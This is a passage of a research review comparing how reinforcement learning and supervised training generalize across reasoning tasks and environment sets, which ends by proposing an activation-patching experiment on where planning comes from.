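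In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did less well when it used one correct solution per problem, but about as well when it used as many responses as reinforcement learning had, roughly 138,000 including wrong ones.

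The best supervised mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of that mixture came from a model that reinforcement learning had trained. The learner used recordings instead of making its own attempts, but another model had already made similar attempts. Hou and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rare solution methods, which appeared more often in the larger datasets. Those datasets also contained more examples of everything else, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

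Other studies vary the number of environments. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models by reinforcement learning on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger set including the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 other environments. Larger sets consistently gave better results. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved mathematics scores more than training on 25,000 real coding problems, although the two sets of problems differed in kind as well as variety.

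The demands of the training environments may matter as much as their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning generalized best from environments that had detailed states and required complex planning. Training on Sokoban even generalized well to a more realistic science simulation. The paper calls this evidence indicative because it covers only a few environments.

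More variety can also make learning worse. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that robots often imitate best when demonstrations of a movement vary moderately, and that the best amount of variation falls as the number of demonstrations grows. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a little task diversity helped agents learn a series of new kinds of task, while a lot hindered them.

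*EnvScaler* (2026) uses the same artificial tool-use environments to produce recordings and to train models by having them act. Supervised training on the recordings raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.7, 4.3 and 11.6 points. Reinforcement learning then raised scores further, though less for smaller models. Because the reinforcement learning followed the supervised training, the experiment does not compare the two as alternatives.

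None of these studies varies the diversity of text and the diversity of action independently and then looks for planning inside the networks. A researcher could pretrain models on narrow or broad text, train each kind with reinforcement learning in few or many environments, and keep the total amount of training equal. Activation patching on unfamiliar problems would then show which models use later steps to choose earlier ones. If the ability to plan comes from text, models trained on broad text and in few environments should plan in almost as wide a range of situations as those trained in many. If it comes from acting, the models trained in few environments should plan only in situations much like those environments.
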